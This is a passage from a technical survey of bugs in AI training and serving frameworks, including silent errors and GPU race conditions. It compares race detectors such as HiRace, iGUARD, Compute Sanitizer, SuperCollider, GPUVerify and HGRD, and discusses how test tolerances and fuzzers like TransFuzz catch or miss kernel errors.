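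*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers 308 bugs, drawn only from closed reports with a linked, accepted pull request. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality and failed builds. The most common root causes were misuse of programming interfaces, configuration errors, incorrect implementation and missing checks on the code's assumptions. Almost every root cause could produce any of the common symptoms, so a symptom alone does little to identify the cause.

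The counts also depend on how each project labels issues and links them to fixes. Yu and colleagues' sample has 168 bugs from DeepSpeed, 131 from Colossal-AI and only 9 from Megatron-LM. A bug enters the sample only if someone labelled the issue and linked it to a fix, so the low count for Megatron-LM doesn't show that it is more reliable. All the failures of automated build and release systems in the sample come from Colossal-AI, partly because DeepSpeed gives such failures a different label.

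Root-cause labels can be ambiguous too. In one DeepSpeed issue, repeated runs with identical inputs and a fixed random seed gave different outputs. Yu and colleagues attribute this to incorrect implementations of positional encoding (the part of a model that represents word order) and of fused computation in the inference kernels. The developers changed 1,155 lines to fix it. A race condition or a read of uninitialised memory would also make outputs vary, and the label does not distinguish between these mechanisms.

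### Silent errors in serving frameworks

In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked only for silent errors. They searched for bug reports containing words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage" in the issue trackers of vLLM and SGLang, two popular frameworks for serving language models, then checked the results by hand. They found 90 silent errors, 48 in vLLM and 42 in SGLang, and classified the 70 whose issues were closed.

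The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was an accuracy regression, in which the text looks normal but the model scores lower on standard benchmarks. Other reports described gibberish, endless repetition, different outputs for identical inputs, or broken tool calls. The root causes were spread across the software:

| Root cause | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | 30.6% | Logic errors in the serving engine, for example in asynchronous execution or in recording GPU operations for replay |
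| Model code | 25.5% | Wrong definitions of a model's architecture, parameters or chat template |
| Kernels | 24.5% | Errors in specialised kernels such as FlashAttention |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | Floating-point error with no fault in the logic |

These percentages match 30, 25, 24 and 19 labels out of 98, so some of the 70 issues probably have more than one label. Roughly a quarter of the labels concern kernels, and almost a fifth concern precision problems in code whose logic was correct. In one of these precision problems, vLLM summed a long series of numbers in a 16-bit format, and rounding errors accumulated until a text-embedding model's results no longer matched those of a reference implementation.

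The search terms influenced the shares. A search for the word "accuracy" will find many accuracy regressions, so 43.8% is not an estimate of their share among all silent errors. The classification also leaves out the 20 open issues, so it underrepresents intermittent faults if those take longer to explain.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, randomly sampled closed bug reports from five programs that run language models: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. Removing reports that were not bugs in the programs left 929. Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms, unexpected output 13%, failures of particular features 11%, abnormal speed or memory use 6%, and "silent errors" only 1%.

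That 1% is based on a narrow definition. Liu and colleagues use the term for hidden faults inside the program, such as a conversion tool that writes a complete-looking but incorrect model file without a warning. They classify wrong answers from a running model as unexpected output, although many of these also come without an error message.

In 102 reports, the unexpected output was the generated text itself. Of these, 37 described garbled characters, 20 meaningless text, 15 an abnormal length and 13 repetition, all of which users can easily see. The other 17 described outputs that differed between setups even with randomness switched off. Users are less likely to report errors that make an answer worse but leave it fluent, because they cannot tell from a single answer that a correct kernel would have given a better one.

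### Earlier surveys of general frameworks

Crashes were also the most common symptom in older work. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,000 bugs, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. The bugs came from accepted pull requests instead of issues, so each had a known fix. Crashes made up 51.4%, incorrect functionality 24.3% and failed builds 18.8%. Of the 243 bugs with incorrect functionality, 115 produced wrong intermediate values, 105 wrong predictions and 23 wrong model structures. Incorrectly implemented algorithms were the most common root cause, with 152 bugs.

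Tambon and colleagues read 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs, or 6.6%. The largest group, with 23 bugs, involved wrong calculations. They rated 13 of these at the highest of four impact levels, meaning the model's results were completely different from what they should have been. Another 15 bugs only displayed a wrong message, and most of these had the lowest impact.

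The number of bugs in a category therefore doesn't show how much damage they did. Even a wrong calculation may leave the model unchanged. In one bug, Keras averaged the loss over batches without accounting for their size. With a loss of 10 for a batch of two examples and 9 for a batch of one, it reported (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5 instead of (2 × 10 + 9)/3 ≈ 9.67. The error affected the reported loss but not the weight updates.

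Another silent bug did alter training. A user set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 0 partway through a run. The optimiser did not apply the change, and the test program's only weight fell from about 0.9 to 0.005 when it should have stayed constant.

### The share caused by synchronisation errors

Few surveys have a category corresponding to synchronisation errors, and those few define it differently. Two surveys concentrate on GPU code. *Characterizing and Detecting CUDA Program Bugs* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) examined code changes in five CUDA projects, including a speech-recognition toolkit and two neural-network libraries, and found 319 bugs, 217 of them in kernel execution. *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied 301 bugs in eight systems that compile kernels from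 high-level descriptions, including Triton, TileLang and XLA.

| Survey | Sample | Concurrency or synchronisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 849 user issues | No separate category |
| Yu and colleagues | 308 bugs with accepted fixes | A category for concurrency errors, outside the four most common causes |
| Gu and colleagues | 70 closed silent errors | No separate category |
| Liu and colleagues | 929 bugs in inference programs | 39 concurrency issues (4.2%) and 3 cases of incorrect synchronisation (0.3%) |
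| Rathnasuriya and colleagues | 301 kernel-compiler bugs | No separate category |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 framework bugs | 26 (2.6%) |
| Tambon and colleagues | 29 silent bugs with identified fixes | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 217 bugs in CUDA kernels | 27 (12%) |

Surveys without a category for synchronisation bugs may still include them. Ma and colleagues mention a race that corrupted checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) on a machine with eight GPUs, but they classify it as a component failure. They place some synchronisation errors among communication failures, which caused 7.1% of training and evaluation issues. Gu and colleagues list an accuracy regression in SGLang caused by an error in its use of two streams, which may have been missing synchronisation between them.

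In surveys that have a category for concurrency bugs, many of the bugs in it are not races between GPU threads. Liu and colleagues describe a llama.cpp variable that several workers shared by mistake, so one worker's choice of tokens could interfere with another's. Yu and colleagues give the example of a Colossal-AI process that cleared a list of gradients after sending them, while other processes might still need the data, which could cause a crash or wrong results. Chen and colleagues describe a TensorFlow table of allocated memory that several threads could update at once. Only 8 of the 26 concurrency bugs in their survey were in the code that implements operators, and 17 of the 26 caused crashes.

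Tambon and colleagues found no concurrency bugs, and they suggest this is because Keras is written in Python and leaves the parallel work to lower layers of TensorFlow, which are mostly written in C++. They compare their result with an earlier survey of TensorFlow as a whole, where the share of concurrency bugs was 0.99%.

The 12% in CUDA kernels is the highest figure, probably because Wu and colleagues looked where such errors occur and worked from code changes, which include bugs that no user reported. Of their 27 synchronisation bugs, 17 appeared as flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others, ten as slow performance, and none as crashes. Only one other kernel bug in the study appeared as flaky tests, so a flaky kernel test strongly suggests a race.

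However, Wu and colleagues also count unnecessary barriers, which slow a kernel down without making its results wrong. If all ten slow cases were of this type, the errors that could change a result would account for 17 of the 217 bugs, or about 8%. The projects predate the asynchronous copy hardware of recent GPUs.

In a language such as Triton, developers work with whole tiles of data and the compiler inserts the synchronisation barriers. Rathnasuriya and colleagues found cases in which the compiler missed necessary synchronisation at the edge of a tile. They group these bugs with wrong instruction order and errors in masks, which are the conditions that stop threads from reading past the end of the data. In their study, 48.84% of the bugs concerned data types and operators. Many bugs appeared only with particular input sizes, for example when the data didn't divide evenly into tiles, and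 they often gave wrong results without raising an error.

### Bugs that issue trackers miss

Surveys of reported issues overrepresent crashes relative to silent errors, because a crash interrupts the user's work and produces a message to paste into a report, while a slightly wrong number does neither. This effect could be large. Crashes were the symptom in 65% of the issue reports that Liu and colleagues studied, but in only 30 of the 217 kernel bugs (14%) sampled by Wu and colleagues. Reporting bias may explain only part of this gap, because the two studies also covered different programs.

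Tambon and colleagues asked 103 TensorFlow users about silent bugs, and 72.8% considered them more problematic than bugs that cause errors or hangs. For each type of silent bug, between 28% and 55% said they had encountered it before. One respondent wrote about wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway". The researchers had emailed more than 4,000 people and posted the questionnaire on Reddit, so the few who answered may have been unusually interested in the subject. Respondents could also report only the bugs they had eventually noticed.

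Searching existing code gives more direct evidence of unreported bugs. *Racer*, a 2026 paper about a tool that checks whether two kernels compute the same result, reports 82 bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown, and attributes 35 of the 82 to checks for races or memory errors. By the time of publication, developers had fixed 29 of the new bugs, and 12 more had been confirmed. Wu and colleagues found 26 previously unknown synchronisation bugs with their own tool, and developers confirmed 10. Both results show that issue trackers miss many bugs, but neither gives the true share of races among all kernel bugs, because each tool finds only the errors it can detect.

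Some bugs are too expensive to reproduce. Yu and colleagues describe a DeepSpeed error that appeared while a user was training a large model on a machine with eight A100 GPUs and 1,024 GB of main memory. Another user could not reproduce it on a smaller machine. A race condition that depends on timing across a large cluster may be even harder to reproduce, and developers may never find its cause. Surveys of public trackers also leave out the private software that many AI companies use to train their models.

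A survey counts a bug that changes every answer and a bug that changes one answer in ten million once each, so even a complete list of bugs would not give the rate of wrong outputs. To estimate that rate, researchers would also need to know how many people ran the faulty version, how often their inputs reached the faulty code, and how often the fault then changed the result. None of these surveys measured all three.

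The accuracy regressions that Gu and colleagues counted are drops on benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers did not test whether the bugs changed refusals or other safety behaviour.

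## How race detectors work and what they miss

A race detector looks for pairs of memory accesses that can race. Dynamic detectors run the kernel and examine what its threads do. Static detectors analyse the code without running it, usually with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions.

A dynamic detector can only report races between memory accesses that took place during the run, so it misses races that other inputs would cause. A static detector can cover all inputs at once, but it may include inputs that never occur in practice and raise false alarms about them.

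### Recording accesses during a run

Most dynamic detectors record the latest accesses to each memory location. *HiRace* (Jacobson, Burtscher and Gopalakrishnan, 2024) uses a compact record for each array element, which stores the last thread that used the element, the number of block and warp barriers that thread had passed, and a short code that summarises earlier accesses. Whenever a thread uses the element, extra instructions compare that thread's barrier counts with the record and then update the record.

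In NVIDIA's example of a 128-thread sum, thread 40 writes to slot 40 before passing any barrier, so the tool records the write at barrier count 0. Thread 0 later reads the slot. If the kernel has its barrier, thread 0 has a count of 1, so the write came safely before the read. If the barrier is missing, both counts are 0 and the tool reports a race, even if thread 0 happened to read the correct number. The tool can detect the race only if both accesses occur during the run.

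The records must be small because a kernel can use billions of memory locations. iGUARD, a detector from 2021, keeps only one earlier writer and one earlier reader for each location. Jacobson and colleagues show how this can hide a race:

```
sum  = data[t];
sum += data[t + 1];
data[t + 1] = sum;
```

Thread 1 reads `data[1]` in the first line. Thread 0 then reads the same element in the second line, and iGUARD replaces thread 1 with thread 0 in its record. When thread 0 writes to `data[1]`, iGUARD compares the write with thread 0's own read and misses the race with thread 1's read. HiRace avoids this because its code can record that several threads of a block have read the element.

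Jacobson and colleagues tested the detectors on 580 small graph-processing kernels from Indigo, a benchmark that generates programs with known bugs. Of these kernels, 346 contained races. The researchers also tried a much simpler test, which was to compare each kernel's output with that of a sequential program. The number of racy kernels found depended heavily on the input:

| Method | Graph with 100 nodes | Graph with 5 nodes |
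|---|---|---|
| HiRace | 346 | 182 |
| iGUARD | 298 | 118 |
| NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer | 92 | 92 |
| Comparing outputs | 301 | 44 |

HiRace found about 90% of the races across the six test graphs, and all its misses came from the two smallest. On the five-node graph, some kernels never reached the faulty line of code, and others did too little work to involve a second thread block. Developers who test with small inputs to save time can miss races in the same way.

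On the larger graph, comparing outputs found about as many racy kernels as iGUARD did, which Jacobson and colleagues call "distressing". Comparing outputs would be harder in a neural network, where correct runs already differ because rounding varies with the order of operations.

CUDA has no standard lock, so iGUARD has to infer locks from typical combinations of atomic operations and fences. It may mistake other code for a lock and miss a race, or fail to recognise an unusual lock and report a race that doesn't exist.

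Keeping these records also takes time and memory. *SuperCollider* (Stephenson, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, measured the slowdown on 59 GPU programs. The geometric mean was 159 times for iGUARD and 178 times for the race check in Compute Sanitizer. At 178 times, a one-minute test takes about three hours. iGUARD also ran out of memory on a program that normally used 15.3 GiB of a 48 GB GPU. A large language model may fill most of its GPU's memory, so developers usually can't run a whole model under such a tool and have to test its kernels separately or on smaller inputs.

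### Compute Sanitizer and PyTorch's stream sanitizer

Compute Sanitizer is NVIDIA's collection of checking tools for CUDA programs. Its race detector, racecheck, looks for reads after writes, writes after reads, and writes after writes that lack the necessary synchronisation. A developer can run it on a compiled program without changing the source.

A racecheck report lists the two threads and the lines of code involved and, for a conflict between two writes, both values. In a sample from NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* manual, thread 0 has written 1 to a byte of shared memory and thread 1 is about to write 2 there. Each report has a severity level. Code that relies on the threads of a warp running in lockstep may produce only a warning, although NVIDIA tells developers to fix it for newer chips.

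A companion tool, synccheck, can report misused barriers, such as a `__syncthreads()` inside an `if` that only some threads enter. For warp barriers, it detects a thread that arrives without being on the list of participants, but misses a listed thread that never arrives.

Racecheck's main limitation is that it only covers shared memory, so it cannot find errors in flags, locks or partial sums that blocks exchange through global memory. This explains its low score in the Indigo test, where most of the races were in global memory.

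PyTorch's CUDA stream sanitizer works on whole GPU operations. It records which tensors (arrays of numbers) each operation uses, and checks whether operations in different streams have the necessary waits between them. PyTorch gives this example of an error it can detect:

```
a = torch.rand(4, 2, device="cuda")      # default stream
with torch.cuda.stream(torch.cuda.Stream()):
    torch.mul(a, 5, out=a)               # new stream, no wait
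```

Without the wait, the random numbers may overwrite part of the product. The sanitizer prints the tensor's address, the stream, the operation and the line of Python that launched it, then stops the program. Developers can switch on the sanitizer with an environment variable, without editing their code. PyTorch still describes the tool as a prototype.

The stream sanitizer does not check for races inside a kernel, and racecheck checks only shared memory. Neither detects a race through global memory between two blocks of the same kernel.

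Compute Sanitizer's memory checker can also report an operation that uses memory before another stream has allocated it or after another stream has freed it. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) show that this check has been on by default since version 2025.4. But it would probably not catch a missing `record_stream` call in PyTorch, because PyTorch's allocator normally reuses memory without returning it to CUDA first.

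### Reading the same value twice

Stephenson and colleagues built a dynamic detector that keeps almost no records. SuperCollider adds a random delay after each ordinary read and then reads the location again. In simplified form:

```
x = data[t];
sleep(random_time);
if (data[t] != x) report_race();
```

A race detector can check an ordinary read by repeating it. If the second read returns a different value, another thread has changed the value without the required synchronisation, so the program must have a race. This method therefore produces no false alarms. SuperCollider checks writes in a similar way, by waiting after a write and then reading the location to see whether another thread has overwritten it.

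The tool found more than 90 races in libraries, benchmarks and sample programs. One was in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library for fast matrix multiplication, and another was in the CUDA Programming Guide. NVIDIA corrected both, along with races in unnamed libraries that had caused failures at run time.

SuperCollider slowed the 59 programs by a geometric mean of 5.88 times, far less than the other two tools did. It can also find races between kernels, between GPUs, and in some cases between the GPU and the CPU. But developers have to recompile their programs to use it, and each report usually identifies only one of the threads involved.

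SuperCollider misses a race if nothing changes the value during the delay. On a five-node Indigo graph, it missed 206 of 266 racy kernels. It can also miss a race if the value changes and then changes back, or if two threads write the same number.

Stephenson and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a race can cause an error even when the threads write the same value. Every thread in a block sets a shared total to 0, and then each adds 1 to it four times with atomic operations. With 128 threads, the result should be 512. A compiler that assumes there is no race could treat the total as private to one thread and replace the whole calculation with the number 4. To detect this pattern, SuperCollider also compares the addresses that the threads of a warp are about to write to.

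The CUTLASS race violated NVIDIA's memory model, but the compiler still produced code that worked as the library's programmers intended. The fix therefore mainly protected the library against changes in future compilers.

### Analysing two threads for all inputs

Static detectors must handle kernels that may run thousands of threads on inputs of any size. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains how GPUVerify, a tool from Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, makes the problem manageable.

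A data race always involves two threads, so GPUVerify analyses two arbitrary threads and assumes that the others could have written anything to shared data. If barriers are the only form of synchronisation, it needs to consider only one order of execution, because a kernel without races gives the same result in every order. GPUVerify can therefore turn the kernel into a sequential program that does the work of both threads and records which addresses they access. A solver then looks for inputs and thread IDs that would make two unsynchronised accesses conflict. If none exist, the kernel has no races for any number of threads, because the two threads were arbitrary.

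Loops make this harder because the tool can't determine in advance how many times they will run. It needs an invariant, a statement that stays true in every iteration. For example, in a kernel with 128 threads, an invariant might be that thread t has written only to positions t, t + 128, t + 256 and so on. GPUVerify generates many candidate invariants from common programming patterns and discards those it cannot prove. If it finds no suitable invariant, it may report a race in a correct kernel. According to Donaldson, users could not easily tell such a report from a real bug.

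The assumption about other threads also causes false alarms. Suppose a kernel writes each result to a position taken from a list that other threads wrote earlier. The kernel has no race if every position occurs only once. GPUVerify assumes that the list could contain anything, including duplicates, so it reports a possible race.

The solvers' running times were also unpredictable. A kernel that one solver handled quickly could take another much longer, and simplifying a program sometimes slowed the analysis. Still, GPUVerify handled most kernels in the benchmark collections its developers tried, and it found several real races.

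FaialAA is a newer static detector. GKLEE falls between static and dynamic detectors. It runs the program but can replace some inputs with symbols that stand for many possible values. This technique, called symbolic execution, covers more cases than an ordinary run but becomes slow in complicated programs. GKLEE then uses concrete values instead, so it can miss races like any other dynamic tool.

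### Why the CPU code matters

A kernel from Kaldi, a speech-recognition toolkit, shows how a static detector can raise a false alarm even when its arithmetic is correct. The kernel copies the upper half of a matrix into the lower half. Nayak and colleagues give a simplified version, in which each thread has two indices, i and j:

```
if (j > i && j < rows)
    A[j * cols + i] = A[i * cols + j];
```

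The matrix is stored row by row, so the element in row r and column c is at position r × cols + c. To find a race, the solver considers a thread (i, j) that writes and a different thread (p, q) that reads. It looks for numbers that meet all of these conditions:

- i < j < rows
- p < q < rows
- j × cols + i = p × cols + q

The last condition means that the first thread writes to the position that the second thread reads. One solution is a matrix with 5 rows and 2 columns. Thread (0, 3) writes to position 3 × 2 + 0 = 6, and thread (1, 4) reads from position 1 × 2 + 4 = 6. The kernel has no barrier or other synchronisation between these accesses, so the detector reports a race.

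This race never occurs in Kaldi, because the CPU code checks that the matrix is square before it launches the kernel:

```
assert(rows == cols);
```

In a square matrix, every write goes to an element below the diagonal (row > column) and every read comes from an element above it, so the reads and writes never overlap. No two threads write to the same element. If the solver is also given the condition rows = cols, it finds no solution and the false alarm disappears.

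Nayak and colleagues therefore built HGRD, a static detector that analyses the CPU code as well as the kernel. Besides assertions, it uses the number of blocks the CPU launches, the limits of loops around a launch, and the fact that a memory allocation's size must be positive. It also tracks whether the CPU code computes several kernel parameters from the same variable.

In one image-processing program, the CPU code launches a kernel with one column of thread blocks for every 16 pixels of image width. A detector that treats the width and the number of blocks as independent may consider two columns of blocks for an image only 16 pixels wide. Threads from the second column would then write into the next row of the image, where other threads are also writing. This race cannot happen in the real program, because it launches two columns of blocks only when the image is at least 32 pixels wide.

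HGRD handles some forms of synchronisation that GPUVerify does not. When two threads access memory while holding locks, it checks whether they must hold the same lock or could hold different ones. It can also find races within a warp. The analysis took up to five minutes per program and does not slow down the program.

### The comparison on 22 programs

In April 2026, Nayak and colleagues compared HGRD with four other tools on 22 programs. Seven programs contained 15 races in total, and the other 15 programs had none.

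| Tool | Type | Races reported | Real races missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGRD | Static | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| iGUARD | Dynamic | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| GKLEE | Mixed | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| GPUVerify | Static | 44 | 0 | 35 |
| FaialAA | Static | 21 | 6 | 16 |

iGUARD missed races in four programs because they did not occur during the test runs. It also slowed the programs down by between 1.5 and 60 times. Of GPUVerify's 35 false alarms, 24 came from programs in which the CPU code ruled out the supposed race. Another five came from a matrix multiplication that used acquire and release operations, which GPUVerify does not recognise as synchronisation.

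The researchers chose the test programs, so these numbers are not general error rates. HGRD's analysis of the CPU code made a difference in 12 of the 15 race-free programs. A random sample of kernels would probably contain fewer such cases, which would improve GPUVerify's results and reduce HGRD's advantage. The result for iGUARD is less likely to reflect an unfair set-up, because one of HGRD's authors also helped develop iGUARD.

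The tools also count races differently. The table lists no misses for GPUVerify, although only nine of its 44 reports were correct and the programs contained 15 races. GPUVerify could not analyse one program, which contained two races. In four other programs it made fewer reports than HGRD, but the researchers did not count any races as missed. FaialAA reports at most one race per kernel. GKLEE could not run eight of the 22 programs, so its four misses and four false alarms come from the other 14.

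Results for the same tool can also vary between studies. Jacobson and colleagues saw no false alarms from iGUARD on the Indigo kernels. Stephenson and colleagues ran a similar test on 446 of these kernels. On the larger graphs, iGUARD reported races in 366 of them, but only 266 contained any. The reason for the disagreement is unclear.

HGRD's perfect score covers only races in global memory, so the tool does not replace racecheck. The test programs do not include attention kernels like those in current language models. The comparison used an RTX 3090, which predates the hardware copy unit TMA, so it provides no evidence about races between ordinary threads and TMA.

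HGRD would also be difficult to use with a framework such as PyTorch. It follows the CPU code of a CUDA program from its start to each kernel launch, but in PyTorch much of the information about matrix sizes comes from a user's Python script, which may not exist when the kernel's developer runs the check.

### Races with asynchronous copies

The most serious gap for recent AI software concerns asynchronous copies. In *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, PyTorch developers report that Compute Sanitizer did not detect the missing async-proxy fences that caused their wrong outputs, so they had to trace the error by other means.

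A detector that assumes a barrier orders all earlier accesses will miss this type of race. To find it, the detector would have to track ordinary and asynchronous accesses separately and check that every reading thread executed the fence before reaching the barrier.

racecheck does cover some simpler errors with asynchronous copies. It can detect a thread that uses copied data without waiting for the copy to finish. Version 2024.4 added support for bulk copies from global to shared memory, one of the operations that TMA performs. Stephenson and colleagues confirmed that racecheck reported an error when such a copy overwrote shared memory that threads were still reading.

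The PyTorch developers described TMA coverage as a known gap that NVIDIA was supposed to close in CUDA 13.3, which was released on May 27, 2026 (NVIDIA, *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes*, 2026). The matching version of Compute Sanitizer appears to be 2026.2, which added support for TMA loads to the memory checker, a tool that looks for invalid addresses rather than races. Version 2026.3 removed some of racecheck's false alarms about barriers that track asynchronous copies. NVIDIA does not mention a check for missing async-proxy fences in the notes for either version, so the gap was probably still open.

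SuperCollider would probably miss these races too. It does not yet add its checks to bulk copies from global to shared memory. It does check the threads' ordinary reads, but the check itself may hide the error. Each thread compares two values before it reaches the barrier, so it must have finished reading both by then. The read that might otherwise have come too late is therefore complete before TMA starts the next copy.

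Stephenson and colleagues created 23 small programs with races that involve newer or less common CUDA features. SuperCollider found 20 of them, Compute Sanitizer 9 and iGUARD 1. The researchers deliberately chose features that few detectors support, so the scores are weak evidence of how the detectors perform on ordinary kernels. The results do show that detectors haven't kept up with the hardware.

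The PyTorch developers were also trying to make these races occur more reliably in unit tests, using tools such as CUTracer. A static detector could also look for the faulty pattern directly. HGRD already checks whether a warp barrier lies on every path between two accesses. A similar rule could require a fence and then a barrier on every path between reading a tile and starting the copy that overwrites it. This would work even if the race never occurred during testing.

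### Kernels from compilers and kernels with proofs

When a compiler such as Triton's leaves out a barrier, the source code contains no mistake, so a detector has to examine the compiler's output. racecheck can do this because it works on compiled programs. SuperCollider runs at a late stage of NVIDIA's compiler, so it could in principle check kernels from Triton or any other language that compiles to NVIDIA's low-level PTX code. HGRD starts from CUDA source code and would need changes to analyse Triton kernels.

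A proof about source code has the same limitation. A kernel may have no races in its source and still give wrong results because the compiler translated it incorrectly. When Donaldson gave talks about GPUVerify, people often asked whether they could trust the GPU compiler.

Some researchers want to prove that a whole program is correct, not only that it has no races, but this has usually taken too much work. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code and a proof of about 165,000 lines. Small changes to the code can also require large changes to the proof, which is a particular problem for AI software because developers update it constantly.

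AI may reduce this work. Donaldson found that by late 2025 language models had become much better at writing formal proofs. A separate program can check each step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL have started a project called Keystone to build verified software this way, including, as one of its main goals, software for serving language models.

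Such a proof would also rule out logic errors like the one in NVIDIA's published fix for its warp sum. No race detector would report that error, because the code has no race.

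## Testing kernels and frameworks against trusted results

A kernel with no races can still compute the wrong result, so developers also run kernels on test inputs and check the outputs before a release. Such a test needs an oracle, a method of deciding whether an output is correct. Multiplying two large matrices by hand is impractical, so testers rely on substitutes for hand-calculated answers, and each substitute misses some errors.

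### Where the right answer comes from

Differential testing runs the same computation on two implementations and compares the outputs. It may compare a GPU kernel with the CPU version of the same operator, or compiled code with ordinary PyTorch. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that benchmarks and AI agents that optimise kernels commonly use this method. Differential testing misses mistakes that both implementations share, and when the outputs disagree, it doesn't show which implementation is wrong.

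A high-precision reference helps with the second problem. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, computes each operator on the CPU with 64-bit numbers and then rounds the result to the format under test. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant digits, so its rounding error is negligible next to that of a 16-bit kernel. The reference can still be wrong if its programmer misunderstood what the operator should do.

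Other tests check a property that every correct output must have. The softmax function, which turns a row of scores into probabilities, should return numbers that add up to 1. A model should give the same outputs after someone saves and reloads it. These checks need no reference answer, but a wrong output can pass them. For example, a faulty softmax kernel could give every score the same probability and still return numbers that add up to 1.

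The property being tested must also be true of the function. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a valid test that a × b equals b × a. A language model adapted it to `fmod`, which returns the remainder of a division. The new test would have reported a bug in correct code, because `fmod(7, 3)` is 1 and `fmod(3, 7)` is 3.

Developers can test a kernel without a known correct answer or a tolerance by running it several times on the same input and requiring bit-identical outputs. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel, written by the company's AI agent, that combined a linear layer, dropout and softmax and appeared to run 104 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel was reading invalid data from shared memory, but it passed every check until Wafer compared repeated runs. However, this method misses logic errors and rejects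 correct kernels that use atomic floating-point additions.

### How a tolerance hides an error

A comparison with a reference has to allow for rounding. PyTorch's `allclose` function accepts an output x for a reference value y if

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol × |y|

where atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is a fraction of the reference value.

Suppose a kernel sums each 128-number row of a matrix and returns the totals in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5. Correct kernels may round at different points, so the developer allows a difference of two steps, or 1.0. That is about 1.6% of a total just above 64, so they set rtol to 0.016 and atol to 0. An indexing error makes the kernel skip the last number in row 3, which is 1.3.

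| Row | Exact total | Kernel's output | Difference | Allowed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 104.1 | 104.0 | 0.1 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 101.2 | 100.0 | 1.2 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 1.59 |

The kernel passes, although rounding an exact total to the nearest multiple of 0.5 changes it by at most 0.25. A test could reveal the error by setting one number in each row to 1 and the rest to 0, then moving the 1 through every position. When the 1 reached the end of row 3, the kernel would return 0 instead of 1, an error larger than any sensible tolerance.

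A test with a fixed absolute tolerance (atol) can miss serious errors when the correct values are small. The probabilities in a softmax over 10,000 scores average 0.0001. If they are all below 0.001, a kernel that returns only zeros passes a test with an atol of 0.001.

Some tests also let part of the output miss the tolerance. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at NVIDIA, sets a "matched ratio" for each test, which is the share of output elements that must be within the tolerance. With a ratio of 99%, ten rows out of 1,000 could be wrong by any amount.

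Testers can reduce these problems by measuring rounding error instead of guessing it. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) runs the reference on each input in both 32-bit and 64-bit precision. It sets the tolerance at four times the 99th percentile of the differences, subject to a small minimum. If the relative tolerance would exceed 0.1%, it records no verdict, because a test that loose would prove little.

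### Fuzzing framework functions

A fuzzer is a program that automatically generates many test inputs. Early fuzzers for deep learning mostly looked for crashes or for differences between implementations. CRADLE (2019) ran the same trained models on several Keras backends and compared their outputs. NNSmith (2023) generated random but valid networks to test deep-learning compilers. These methods find real bugs but miss many more. Sarkar cites an evaluation by Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang in which seven fuzzers for framework functions together detected only 6.5% of real-world bugs.

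Silent bugs are difficult for a fuzzer because each function needs its own oracle. Zhang and colleagues get these oracles from old bug reports. Their tool, TransFuzz, assumes that functions which do similar jobs tend to have similar bugs, and it works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a PyTorch bug report and its fix. It extracts the faulty function, the conditions that trigger the bug and the check that reveals it.
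2. TransFuzz ranks PyTorch's other functions by how closely their descriptions match that of the faulty one.
3. A language model rewrites the test for the ten most similar functions, and TransFuzz runs the new programs. If it finds a bug, it continues with further functions.
4. A language model reviews each apparent bug. It compares the symptom with the original one and considers whether the test would also fail on correct code.

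The researchers generated 35,909 test programs from 7,466 past issues and spent a total of $89 on model fees. They report 79 previously unknown bugs, of which 31 were silent bugs in PyTorch and 48 were crashes in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore framework. Twelve received CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public register of security flaws. Only one of those twelve was a silent bug, in which a quantised sigmoid function behaved differently after it was saved and reloaded.

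Of the 31 silent bugs, 23 had existed for more than three years, and comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31. Only a few could directly change a network's numbers, including wrong results from `add` and `addcmul` and a wrong gradient for the hardswish activation function. Seven produced wrong messages, and many of the 14 in the largest group concerned the handling of random seeds or global settings. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether any of the bugs had changed a real model.

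About 29% of the silent bugs that TransFuzz reported were false alarms. Even experts with access to all the code can need a long time to tell a bug from rounding. In one false alarm, an attention function gave different gradients in compiled and ordinary PyTorch. The report passed all the automatic checks, and PyTorch's developers first marked it as high priority, but after several rounds of discussion they concluded that the compiler's optimisations had caused an acceptable rounding difference.

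### Fuzzing a busy inference server

A function can pass every test when run on its own and still give wrong results on a server that handles many requests at once. Servers save time by keeping a KV cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. Requests that begin with the same text can share parts of this cache. If the server mixes up cache entries, one user's request may affect another user's answer.

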